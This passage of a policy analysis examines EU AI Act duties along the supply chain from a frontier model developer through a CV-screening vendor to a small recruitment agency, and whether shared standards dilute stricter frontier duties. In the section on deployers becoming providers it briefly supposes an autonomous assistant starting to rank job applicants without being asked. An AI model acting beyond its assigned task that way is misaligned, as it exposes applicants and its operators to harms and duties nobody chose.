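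The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum information the developer must provide, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, size and licence, and the type and origin of its training data. Test results aren't on the list; the developer records them in a separate file, which the AI Office and national authorities can request. The software company could therefore receive everything on the list and still not know whether the model rates a CV lower because of a career gap. It can argue that understanding a model's limitations requires test results, but the list doesn't clearly entitle it to them.

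From December 2027 the two companies also need a written agreement. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, it must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the software company needs to comply fully with the Act. In 2026 the European Union added suppliers of AI models to this rule by name and made breaches punishable by fines, with the same cap as for most other duties.

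The agreement should cover updates. Suppose the software company has tested its tool on 2,000 CVs, and the developer then replaces the model with a newer version. The test results now apply only to the old version of the tool. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes a similar problem in an imaginary hospital. One AI system estimates how risky an operation is, and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm about a patient. An update that makes the first system more accurate can make the second less reliable, even though the second hasn't changed. A good agreement would oblige the developer to announce new versions in advance and let the software company repeat its test on them before the old version is withdrawn.

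A company with 20 staff has little leverage to demand such terms from a frontier developer. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms free of charge, which would at least give small firms a text to cite in negotiations. The fines may help more, since both companies have a duty to agree on terms and a fine based on turnover would be far larger for the developer.

Open models make this harder. The developer of a model that anyone may use and modify is exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses systemic risk. But the exemption for open-source components in Article 25(4) does not cover general-purpose models. On a literal reading, the exempt developer would still need a written agreement with every company that puts its model into a high-risk system, including companies it doesn't know about. The software company may also have downloaded the model from a website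 that hosts thousands of them. CERRE (2025) observes that the Act barely addresses these platforms, although they could be pivotal for sharing information about risks.

### From the software company to the agency

The agency's main source of information is the instructions for use. The Act defines these as information from the provider about, in particular, a system's intended purpose and proper use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 27*). Article 13 requires them to include the tool's accuracy, known circumstances in which it could cause harm, measures for human oversight and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups of people.

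How useful the instructions are to a recruiter depends heavily on whether the software company considers it appropriate to include accuracy figures for specific groups. Suppose the instructions give an overall accuracy of 91%. If a fifth of applicants have a long career gap, the software could be 75% accurate for them and 95% accurate for everyone else. A recruiter who has only the overall figure would not know to read the CVs with long gaps herself.

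### What the agency must do with the tool

Most of the agency's own duties don't require it to see inside the tool. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it has to:

- follow the instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- ensure that the data it uploads are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them
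- monitor how the tool works
- keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them
- tell applicants that it uses the tool in making decisions about them

The word "authority" matters in a small firm because a recruiter who can spot a bad ranking but needs the owner's permission to depart from it can't oversee much when the owner is away. The agency may also need a contract term covering the logs, since the tool runs on the software company's servers and the agency may have no copy. The evidence could be gone if an applicant complains in the seventh month.

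If the agency has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when recruiters follow the instructions, it must tell the software company and the authority without undue delay and stop using the tool. After a serious incident, it must inform the software company immediately, then the authority. It must also use the instructions when it carries out a data protection impact assessment. Nannini and colleagues add that AI agents that screen and rank candidates can trigger the EU's data protection rules on automated decisions. An agency whose recruiters accept every ranking without reading it may therefore have a legal problem under those rules too.

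The employer's duty to inform workers and their representatives wouldn't apply to the agency's job applicants, but it would apply if the owner used the tool to decide which recruiter to promote.

The agency's monitoring is more useful to others than to the agency. In the earlier example, the agency interviewed 32 of 160 applicants without a long career gap and 4 of 40 with one. Even if the tool and the recruiters treated both groups alike, a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in seven. If ten agencies had the same figures and the software company combined them, the difference would appear by chance less than one time in 100,000. The software company could then check its own rankings to find out whether the tool or the recruiters caused the difference, which an agency will probably never learn if it doesn't share its count.

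Some biases are harder to measure because the agency would need data on health or ethnic origin, which European law protects strictly. The amended Act lets deployers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and no other data would do, but no other party may have access to the data. The agency could therefore count how many disabled applicants reached an interview, but it couldn't send the individual records to the software company, whose engineers could explain the result.

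### Who must assess effects on fundamental rights

According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, some deployers must also assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination, before they start using it. The assessment covers how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what specific harms those people could face, how humans will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the authority.

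The duty applies to public bodies, to private organisations that provide public services, and to deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as areas where private organisations provide public services. The agency fills office jobs for private employers, so the duty almost certainly doesn't apply to it. Whether the duty applied would be less clear if the agency also found work for unemployed people under a contract with the city.

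A public hospital that bought the same CV tool would have to do the assessment, although a bad ranking would harm applicants equally in either place. The legislators exempted thousands of small firms from a form that many would fill in badly. But a firm of twelve people can work out in an afternoon who could be harmed and how they can complain, and the agency should do this even though it is exempt.

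### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on all the duties of a provider without writing any code. Under Article 25, it takes on these duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't foresee it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

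The table applies these rules to the agency. Most of the cases come from Schnurr's examples.

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The agency offers the tool to employers under its own brand | The agency becomes the provider, though a contract can allocate the tasks differently |
| It adds staff appraisals and analysis of applicants' videos, which nobody had assessed | Probably a substantial modification, so it becomes the provider |
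| It writes a prompt template that makes a general assistant rank CVs | It becomes the provider of a new high-risk system |
| It uses a tool assessed for office jobs to fill warehouse jobs as well | Unclear |
| It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's settings | Unclear |
| Recruiters have a general assistant summarise CVs but rank them by hand | Unclear |
| The software company switches to a newer model | The agency stays a deployer; the software company may need a new assessment |

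Writing a prompt template is the easiest mistake for a small firm to make. An office manager could do it in an hour to save the cost of a subscription, and the agency would then need technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment. An assistant that acts on its own could start ranking applicants without being asked. Schnurr considers the rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to that case, because it assumes that somebody chose the purpose.

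For the unclear cases, Schnurr recommends criteria and lists of examples, as regulators already have for medical device software. He warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers. CERRE's members include Apple and Microsoft, and some members supported or contributed to the series, so readers may want to discount his warning a little. But the worry is reasonable for the agency too, since it could hardly risk changing a setting if each change might make it a provider. The software company can prevent much of the problem by assessing a range of settings in advance and stating that range in the instructions. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on substantial modification and the value chain among the Commission's work for 2026.

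When a deployer becomes the provider, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but has to help the new one. Under the 2026 amendment, this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. The original provider may still protect its trade secrets.

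The original developer doesn't owe this handover if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The exception makes little sense for the CV tool, which is already high-risk, but it suits a general assistant well. The assistant's developer can forbid such changes in one sentence of its terms of use, and an agency that builds a ranking tool on the assistant anyway will have a provider's duties but no right to the handover. The rule on written agreements has no such exception, so the agency could argue that the developer still owes it an agreement, though a developer whose terms forbid the use has a good reason to refuse.

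This is fair to developers, who can't prepare documentation for every use they have ruled out, but it is hard on small firms that don't read terms of use. Developers could reduce the harm by having the assistant warn a user who asks it to rank job applicants.

### Supplier controls in ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework address the same gap from the buyer's side. Under Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation allocates responsibilities between itself, its suppliers and its customers, and has a process for ensuring that what it buys fits its approach to responsible AI. Annex B's guidance adds that it should obtain adequate documentation from its suppliers and require them to correct a system that doesn't perform as intended. Another group of controls covers the information an organisation gives users of its systems.

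If both the software company and the agency adopted the standard, their controls would complement each other, since the company would prepare information and the agency would ask for it. If only the agency adopted it, the agency would have a procedure for asking but no right to an answer. Its remedy would be to cancel the subscription, which would help only if a competitor disclosed more.

NIST's framework acknowledges that a developer may measure risk differently from the organisation that uses its system, and may not be open about its methods. The outcomes under the Govern function include policies for third-party risks and contingency plans for failures in third-party systems that the organisation considers high-risk. Under the Manage function, the organisation monitors the third-party resources it uses, including pre-trained models.

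The contingency plan is the most useful of these for the agency, which can write it without the vendor and reuse its instructions for switching off the ranking. The plan also makes it realistic to meet the AI Act's duty to stop using a risky tool, since a firm with no alternative will be tempted to keep using it.

Neither text can oblige the frontier developer to disclose a test result to the software company; that would require a law or a contract.

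### Whether useful information arrives

There is little evidence on what small deployers receive from model developers. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies from January 2022 to March 2026, and 12 regulatory documents and standards, on accountability for applications built on language models. It concluded that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring them. Technical researchers measured hallucination and bias, but governance researchers measured neither oversight nor people's ability to obtain redress.

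The review covers more than documentation for deployers. It shows that there is little basis for claiming that such documentation works, but not that it fails. The review also states that the high-risk duties have applied since August 2026, but the amendment postponed them, so nobody has yet been able to study instructions for use under the Act.

The most direct evidence is still DSIT's consultation, in which organisations that rent AI complained that they could see little of their vendors' work. The consultation does not show whether they had asked their vendors about it or what the vendors would have said.

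A better study would be cheap. Researchers could recruit 100 small firms that use hiring software, have each ask its vendor for accuracy figures by group, and count how many get a usable answer within a month. If they repeated this in 2028, they could see whether Article 13 had made a difference.

### Duties for suppliers or competence for users

One response to the agency's position is to place most duties on the companies above it in the supply chain. Schnurr wants clearer rules so that responsibility follows "the actors best placed to manage risk". The deployer is rarely the best placed to manage bias in the model or the tool. If a proper bias test costs the software company €20,000 and it has 500 customers, that is €40 per customer. If each customer had to commission its own test at the same price, they would spend €10 million in total, and most would test the same thing.

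This works less well when nobody upstream is clearly responsible. Engler and Renda criticised the original proposal for the AI Act because it assumed a linear chain, in which one organisation puts a system on the market and is responsible for it. They described seven arrangements that the law would have to cover. The problem remains with the agency's prompt template. The developer has forbidden the use and there is no software company in between, so all the duties fall on the agency.

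Suppliers also can't control what happens in the agency's office. The software company can write that recruiters should read the CVs at the bottom of the list, but it can't make them do it. It doesn't know that the agency has begun uploading scanned CVs that the tool misreads, or that one recruiter prefers a free chatbot.

These failures are the reason to require minimum competence from every user. The AI Act's AI literacy duty came close to such a rule before the 2026 amendment softened it.

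A more serious problem than cost is that a general competence requirement protects applicants only when the user can see a fault in the tool and has the power to act on it. If the bias lies in the tool's training data, even a well-trained recruiter will not see it in twenty CVs. When something goes wrong, the vendor could also point to her training certificate as if she had been able to detect the problem.

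Suppliers should therefore do whatever requires access to the model, the training data or results from many customers, and should have to explain what they find in terms a recruiter can use. Users would then only need to know what the tool is for, where it tends to go wrong and whom to tell when it does, and to be able to overrule it. Article 26 already comes close to this for high-risk systems. How well it works will depend on whether the supplier's instructions describe the tool's weaknesses, because a recruiter can't watch for ones she hasn't been told about.

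### A list for the agency

The agency can do these things itself:

- write down what the tool is for, and ask the software company before using it for anything else
- give at least two people the authority to overrule the ranking or switch it off
- read some CVs from the bottom of the list every week
- count who reaches an interview, and send the totals to the software company
- tell applicants about the tool and how to complain
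- forbid recruiters to rank applicants with a general chatbot

It has to obtain these from the software company, which will need the frontier developer's help with some of them:

- accuracy figures for different groups of applicants, and the tool's known weaknesses
- a list of the settings it may change without becoming a provider
- notice before the tool or the underlying model changes
- access to the logs for at least six months
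- the name of someone who will answer when it reports a problem

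## Whether common standards dilute strict duties or spread good practice

The agency's list is mostly ordinary good management, and a common standard could bring something like it to thousands of firms that have never written one. Critics worry that a frontier developer's stricter duties might weaken if it could show the same certificate as the agency. Small firms could improve while the most powerful companies do less. Researchers can test these claims only if each side explains, step by step, how a common standard changes what an organisation does.

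### How dilution could happen

A general certificate could replace a stricter duty. Suppose a frontier developer obtains an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers how it manages AI, not what its models can do. A regulator or large customer accepts the certificate without asking whether the developer's model helps people break into computer networks. The developer then spends less on testing for this. This account would be wrong if certified developers still had to produce test results as often as before, or if they kept spending the same amount on tests.

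Dilution could also begin in the drafting committee, because standards bodies work by consensus. Suppose ten companies are drafting a rule on outside testing before release. Seven already give testers twenty days, two give five days, and one doesn't allow outside testing. All ten might agree to "testing where appropriate". If a legislature later treats that text as sufficient, the seven have a reason to cut back. Researchers could check for this by comparing early drafts with the final text, and the final text with what the leading companies were already doing.

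The EU's code for general-purpose models gives some support to the idea that consensus dilutes strict duties. Its independent experts set a minimum time for tests, while ISO/IEC 42001, a consensus text, does not. But the experts were writing for a few companies and the ISO committee for organizations of all kinds, so the difference could come mostly from the audience rather than from consensus.

A shortage of auditors is another possible cause. If 50,000 small firms wanted certificates and each first audit took three and a half days, the audits would take 175,000 days, or a year's work for more than 1,100 auditors at 150 audit days each. The EU's frontier rules might cover fifteen companies, and auditing each for a month would take about 300 working days. Small firms could therefore buy up nearly all the auditors' time.

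Audits of small firms would harm frontier oversight only if the same people could do both jobs, and few auditors who can check a recruitment agency's records could judge a test of whether a model helps users make biological weapons. Demand from small firms might even bring more people into the profession, some of whom would later specialise. A shortage of qualified people is a more realistic worry inside a regulator, where a handful of technical staff might have to both answer small firms' questions and read frontier developers' reports.

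### How good practice could spread

Large customers can impose a standard on their suppliers. An employer that hires through the agency could require an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the agency would then have to show an auditor that recruiters check the tool's rankings. Car makers have done this with ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, by Potoski and Prakash, reports that Ford required its suppliers to obtain certification.

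CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* lists supplier requirements among the reasons organisations use standards day to day. The survey had 861 responses, mostly from small and medium-sized firms and European organisations. It covers standards in general and its respondents already use them, so it can't show how many small firms a customer's demand would reach. The claim that customers spread good practice would fail if suppliers got certified without changing how they work.

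A shared vocabulary is an easier way to spread practice. If "impact assessment" means the same thing to the agency and to three software companies, the office manager can send all three the same request and compare the answers. Researchers could measure whether firms that use the standard terms get usable answers sooner. The benefit disappears if two companies use the same term for different things, as ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act do with "risk".

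Small firms can also copy a template. An agency that would never write an AI policy from scratch might adapt one in an afternoon and give it to its recruiters, or it might save the file and forget about it. To find out which happened, a researcher would have to visit six months later and check whether recruiters know who can switch off the ranking. Templates and vocabulary don't need an auditor, so evidence that certificates do little would not count against them.

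### Responsible Care

The longest-studied industry standard without penalties is Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created in October 1989 and made a condition of membership. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

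The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than a hundred management practices. Members had to keep reducing waste and emissions but could decide how much and how. A company could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the programme's first decade, no outsider had to verify the results, and the association did not expel anyone for falling short.

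King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked, using the toxic emissions that 3,606 American factories had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with those they would expect from one of its size in the same branch of the industry.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme. Members then improved no faster than companies outside it. In some calculations they improved more slowly, but that result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. Few firms joined or left during the period, so this stricter method had little data to draw on. A safe conclusion is that the programme did not speed up its members' progress.

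The industry's toxic emissions still fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept to their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the firms that stayed out. Without the comparison with non-members, a company could have wrongly cited the industry's overall fall in emissions as proof that Responsible Care worked.

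*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) reported worse results than earlier research. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that joining the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase equals nearly four years of average progress. Firms that join may differ from others in ways that also affect pollution. To account for this, the study used outside influences on joining, such as whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. The estimate therefore assumes that this earlier membership affected pollution only through the programme, which is hard to verify.

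The programme made independent certification compulsory in 2005. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* examined 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare, which makes a modest improvement hard to detect, and certification may have improved things that the study did not measure. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that an audit requirement will make a weak standard effective.

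King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power, whose operators created their own institute to improve safety. The institute had fewer members, they faced less competition, and a government regulator could punish those who ignored it. Twice, the institute gave the regulator its critical assessment of a member, and the regulator then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article King wrote for his business school, Tuck, lists pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation as a feature of effective programmes, along with clear and impartial checks.

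Frontier developers resemble both the chemical and nuclear power industries. Each developer sets its own capability thresholds, much as chemical companies chose their own targets for waste. But there are few of them, as in nuclear power, and authorities in Europe and California can now penalise some of their failures. The comparison therefore supports letting outside assessors such as METR take serious faults to an authority with the power to act.

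### Environmental, quality and safety certificates

ISO 14001 is closer to ISO/IEC 42001 than Responsible Care is. It requires a management system, companies with poor records may join, and most of its value to them comes from a certificate. King et al. point out that certified management standards prescribe practices inside an organisation but do not constrain the quality of its output. A certified factory may therefore still pollute heavily.

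The evidence on emissions is more favourable. In *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act treats as major sources of pollution, and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. In a companion study of about 3,700 facilities, they found that certified ones also spent less time violating government regulations than they would have without certification, after allowing for the facilities' earlier records and reasons for joining.

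Potoski and Prakash think the value companies place on a good reputation can explain this. Setting up an environmental management system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. Companies accept the expense because regulators, customers and neighbours respect the certificate. The audit makes it harder to gain that reputation without doing the work. The system also helps a factory notice violations it had committed out of ignorance. Potoski and Prakash say they have no direct evidence for these explanations.

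Nemati, Zheng and Hu, however, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, list four studies that found no relationship between certification and environmental performance, and others that found no significant evidence of an effect. They suspect that certification affects clean and dirty facilities differently, which averages don't show. A heavy polluter might seek certification to reduce public pressure and inspections. The certificate could then have little effect on its pollution, or pollution could even increase afterward.

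For AI, this possibility matters more than the average effect. If a standard made 1,000 small deployers slightly more careful and one frontier developer slightly less careful, a study of all 1,001 would show an average improvement, even though the dilution argument is about the frontier developer.

Research on firms that adopt ISO 9001, the quality management standard, is encouraging. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared adopters with similar non-adopters in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Those that survived had faster growth in sales, employment and average earnings than surviving non-adopters. Their injury rates fell slightly, although total injury costs did not.

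For the agency, this is a reason to think written procedures needn't stifle a small firm. It provides less evidence about job applicants, because sales, jobs and wages benefit the company and its staff, and a recruitment agency could grow quickly with a tool that treats parents unfairly.

The best evidence that a management standard can reduce harm comes from workplace safety. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official American injury data. They studied OHSAS 18001, on which ISO later based its safety standard. Certification reduced injuries and illnesses by an estimated 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by an estimated 24%. The standard requires procedures but sets no limit on injuries, so a process standard can evidently change results.

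### What selection hides

Viswanathan and colleagues also found that workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to seek certification. This selection effect can mislead a buyer, as some invented figures show. Suppose that workplaces about to be certified have 4 injuries a year per 100 workers, while similar workplaces have 5. Two years later the certified group has 3.2 and the other group still has 5. A buyer who compares them sees a gap of 1.8 injuries, but a gap of 1.0 existed before certification. Certification can explain only the remaining 0.8, which is a fifth of the original 4.

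This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any advantage that stays constant, but not one that arrives with the certificate. If a company appoints a new director who orders safer machinery and applies for certification in the same month, the researchers will attribute some of the machinery's effect to the certificate. Matching certified workplaces with similar ones helps, but researchers can match only on what they can observe.

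Voluntary standards can attract either the better or the worse firms in an industry. Careful firms were the ones that joined in workplace safety, while more polluting firms joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program. How much to discount a certificate therefore depends on why companies in that industry want it.

The same problem affects frontier AI. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and had the two highest scores when Stelling and colleagues rated the safety frameworks of twelve companies. Their scores should not be credited to the certificates, because both companies had been working on dangerous capabilities before they were certified, and a laboratory that already has policies, records and safety staff will find certification easier.

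Some organisations also adopt a standard in name only. They write the procedures, pass the audit and carry on as before. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that ISO-certified firms in China chose how fully to comply, depending on their own capabilities and on their customers' preferences, monitoring and expected penalties. Research on ISO 14001 has found that facilities which implement it well outperform uncertified ones, while those which implement it poorly do not.

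A customer can therefore weaken a standard by asking only for the certificate. If an employer files the agency's certificate and never mentions it again, the recruiters have little reason to keep reading the CVs at the bottom of the list. If the employer asks each year how many applicants with career gaps reached an interview, which takes almost no effort, the agency has to keep counting.

### Common requirements with different checks

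A standard can set the same requirements for everyone and still subject large organisations to stricter checks, as the card companies' security standard, PCI DSS, does. It applies to any business that stores, processes or transmits payment card data, from a corner shop to an airline. All must protect the data, restrict access to it and keep their systems secure.

The card companies sort merchants into levels by number of transactions. Visa and Mastercard require a formal annual assessment and a detailed report from merchants with more than six million of their card transactions a year. Most smaller merchants fill in a self-assessment questionnaire, and many also need regular scans of their systems for weaknesses. A merchant that has lost card data may have to undergo the formal assessment whatever its volume.

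The questionnaire also varies with how a merchant takes payments. A shop that leaves all card handling to a payment company answers a few dozen questions, while one that stores card numbers answers a couple of hundred. The first shop still has duties, but much of the standard concerns equipment it doesn't have. The agency is in a similar position with its CV tool.

The levels work because the number of transactions is a fair measure of what a thief could steal. The number of job applicants could serve the same purpose for hiring software. A vendor whose tool ranks two million applications a year could be required to get an outside test, while one whose tool ranks 2,000 could submit its own. The calculation of audit time for ISO/IEC 42001 starts from staff numbers instead, so the starting figure would be low for a vendor with 20 employees, even if its tool ranked millions of applicants.

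Transaction counts would be a poor measure of the risk from frontier models, because a developer could have an extremely dangerous model and no customers. Card fraud is also easier to repair than the harm such a model could cause, since a bank can cancel a stolen card and refund the money. Merchants take PCI DSS seriously largely because they need to accept cards. No comparable group of companies can cut off a frontier developer, although cloud providers might come close if the developer rents its computers from them.

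Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme has a much shorter text, with five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, control of user accounts and protection against malware. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers questions about these controls and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the organisation's devices and systems against them. A small firm can get the basic certificate for a few hundred pounds.

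The British government reports that organisations with the controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. In its 2024 evaluation, about four in five users were confident that the controls protected them against common attacks. Confidence is weak evidence of safety, and selection may explain some of the difference in claims, because a firm that seeks a security certificate probably also trains its staff and keeps backups. Even if selection accounted for half of the difference, the scheme would still be good value for a firm of twelve people.

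A similar scheme for small users of AI could require a few fixed controls from the agency's list, which the agency could meet without a consultant. These would probably prevent fewer problems than the equivalent cybersecurity controls, because attackers use the same few methods against thousands of firms, while a fault in a CV tool has little in common with one in a tool that answers customers' letters.

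The main safeguard against Cyber Essentials diluting stricter duties is its limited scope. It is not presented as a way to protect a government ministry from a foreign intelligence service, and a buyer can hardly mistake its five basic controls for a full security programme. A long general standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, may look as if it covers everything.

### A stricter tier for the largest banks

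Banking regulators have gone further and raised the requirement itself for the most important institutions. A bank's capital is roughly what its shareholders would have left after the bank paid everything it owes, and this capital absorbs losses before depositors do. Under the international Basel rules, banks need top-quality capital worth at least 4.5% of their risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans and investments count for more. A further 2.5% serves as a buffer for bad years.

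About thirty banks whose failure could damage the world's financial system must hold extra capital equal to 1% to 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets. Regulators set this surcharge by scoring each bank on its size, links to other institutions, complexity, cross-border business, and how hard its services would be to replace. A bank with €1 trillion in risk-weighted assets and a 2% surcharge needs another €20 billion of capital. A small savings bank uses the same definition of capital but has no surcharge.

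The capital surcharge on large banks is evidence against the idea that a common core must weaken the requirements for the top tier. The shared definition of capital makes the surcharge simple to state, because everyone agrees what an extra 2% is a percentage of. It also makes cheating harder, since a large bank can't meet the surcharge with something that wouldn't count as capital elsewhere. None of this proves that 2% is enough, and the banks have lobbied over the figures for years.

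AI has no equivalent of capital. A regulator can't require the frontier developer to be 2% safer than the agency, because there is no common unit for measuring their safety. The stricter tier has to consist of different duties, such as testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks, and a common definition of risk assessment helps only with how a developer records them. Capital also pays for losses after they happen, but if the laboratory of forty researchers published a model that could help someone make a weapon, no financial reserve could recover the copies.

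Even so, the way regulators select these banks is a useful precedent. They combine several indicators, review the list every year and can use judgement. This is closer to the European Commission's power to designate models than to the fixed compute threshold in California and New York.

### Certificates and small firms in AI

Very few organisations hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. NovelVista, a training company, cites industry estimates of about 350 worldwide by mid-2026 and says that ISO keeps no official consolidated count. *Among the Giants* (2026), a certified company's press release published on LiveNews.co.nz in October, puts the number at fewer than 400, with fewer than ten in Malaysia. Both figures come from companies with a commercial interest, and neither source gives a full breakdown by country or sector, so the figures show only the order of magnitude.

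Older standards are far more common. ISO's 2024 survey, as summarised by Global STD (2025), counted about 1.47 million ISO 9001 certificates. A standard less than three years old can't be expected to match that, but Potoski and Prakash report that ISO 14001 already had more than 36,000 registered facilities about five years after its launch.

The holders include the companies that the dilution argument is about. The think tank CEPA lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud and IBM, in addition to Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and calls the standard AI's first global trust mark. CEPA expects many companies to want both the international certificate and the new European quality management standard. Large companies can afford the duplication, but small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors.

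Certification has not yet spread good practice among small deployers. The Estonian standards body EVS reports in *ISO/IEC 42001* that 20% of EU enterprises used AI in 2025. That is hundreds of thousands of firms, compared with a few hundred certificates worldwide. Some of these firms may have adopted parts of the standard without an audit, but nobody counts them.

Surveys of small firms provide less evidence about what works than about what is missing. Neither the figures CSET cites nor the British consultation compares firms that follow a common standard with firms that don't. Chaturvedi and colleagues found no shared measures of accountability in the research they reviewed, so two surveys that both reported "good governance" might have measured different things.

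There is also no sign that small firms have caused a shortage of auditors, since a few hundred certificates don't take many people to audit. The supply of auditors is still new. Britain's accreditation service approved its first certifier for the standard, BSI, around the turn of 2026, and BSI has since added an American accreditation to its British and Dutch ones. A shortage could appear quickly if large customers began to demand certificates from every supplier.

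Aventra Group, the Malaysian technology provider in the press release, already advertises certification as a substitute for vendor reviews. It says its certified framework lets clients "entirely bypass" reviews that would otherwise take months. For some clients this may be harmless. If fifty customers each send the same long questionnaire about passwords and policies, one audit can replace much of that repeated work. But a client that buys hiring software without reviewing it loses the chance to ask how accurate the tool is for applicants with career gaps, which the certificate doesn't show.

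It is not established that any frontier developer has offered an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in place of a frontier duty, or that any authority has accepted one. Existing laws leave little room for this substitution. The certificate brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and California requires large developers to publish their own thresholds whatever certificates they hold. The defence in Texas comes closest to allowing such a substitution, but Texas has no separate frontier duties for a general framework to replace.

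A common standard could still dilute strict duties in less visible ways. A frontier developer might certify its office products and let customers assume that the auditors had examined its most capable model. A legislator who hears that every leading laboratory has passed an international audit might see less need for a new law. Researchers would have trouble finding such a case, because there would be no record of a law that nobody proposed.

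### Rare disasters and models that change quickly

Most of the older studies concern harms that happen often enough to measure. Factories emit chemicals every day, and a few thousand workplaces produce enough injuries for a 20% fall to stand out. Suppose each of fifteen frontier developers had a 1% chance a year of contributing to a catastrophe, and a standard cut this to 0.8%. Over ten years, the expected number of catastrophes would fall from 1.5 to 1.2. That reduction would be well worth having, but nobody could tell from the record whether the standard had worked.

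A standard that reduces ordinary accidents may not reduce rare ones. A developer could become much better at answering complaints and correcting biased outputs without improving its security against theft. The evidence from workplace safety therefore applies fairly well to the agency and the software company, whose faults recur and can be counted, but poorly to the frontier developer's worst risks.

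AI systems can also change faster than the machinery in the studies of factories and workplaces, most of which stayed recognisable over the ten years or more that the studies cover. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that an AI provider can change a model's parameters, safeguards and instructions after release, so the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running the following week. With surveillance audits a year apart, an auditor could approve procedures for one model and return after its developer had replaced it several times. Good procedures might still apply, since a rule that every new model must be tested before release doesn't depend on the model, but a list of approved tests would go out of date much sooner.

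Some harm from a frontier model would be irreversible, so regulators shouldn't wait for the kind of proof that King and Lenox could offer. Their study needed years of past pollution and emissions reports that factories had to file by law, and they warned that similar research would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no such record yet, though the incident reports that Europe and California now require could become one.

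To look for dilution before anyone is harmed, the AI Office could ask each signatory of the EU's code how many days its staff and outside testers spent on each of the four named dangers, and compare the year before certification with the year after. If the days fell at certified companies and held steady at the others, with no drop in the number or capability of new models to explain the difference, the Office would have a reason to intervene.
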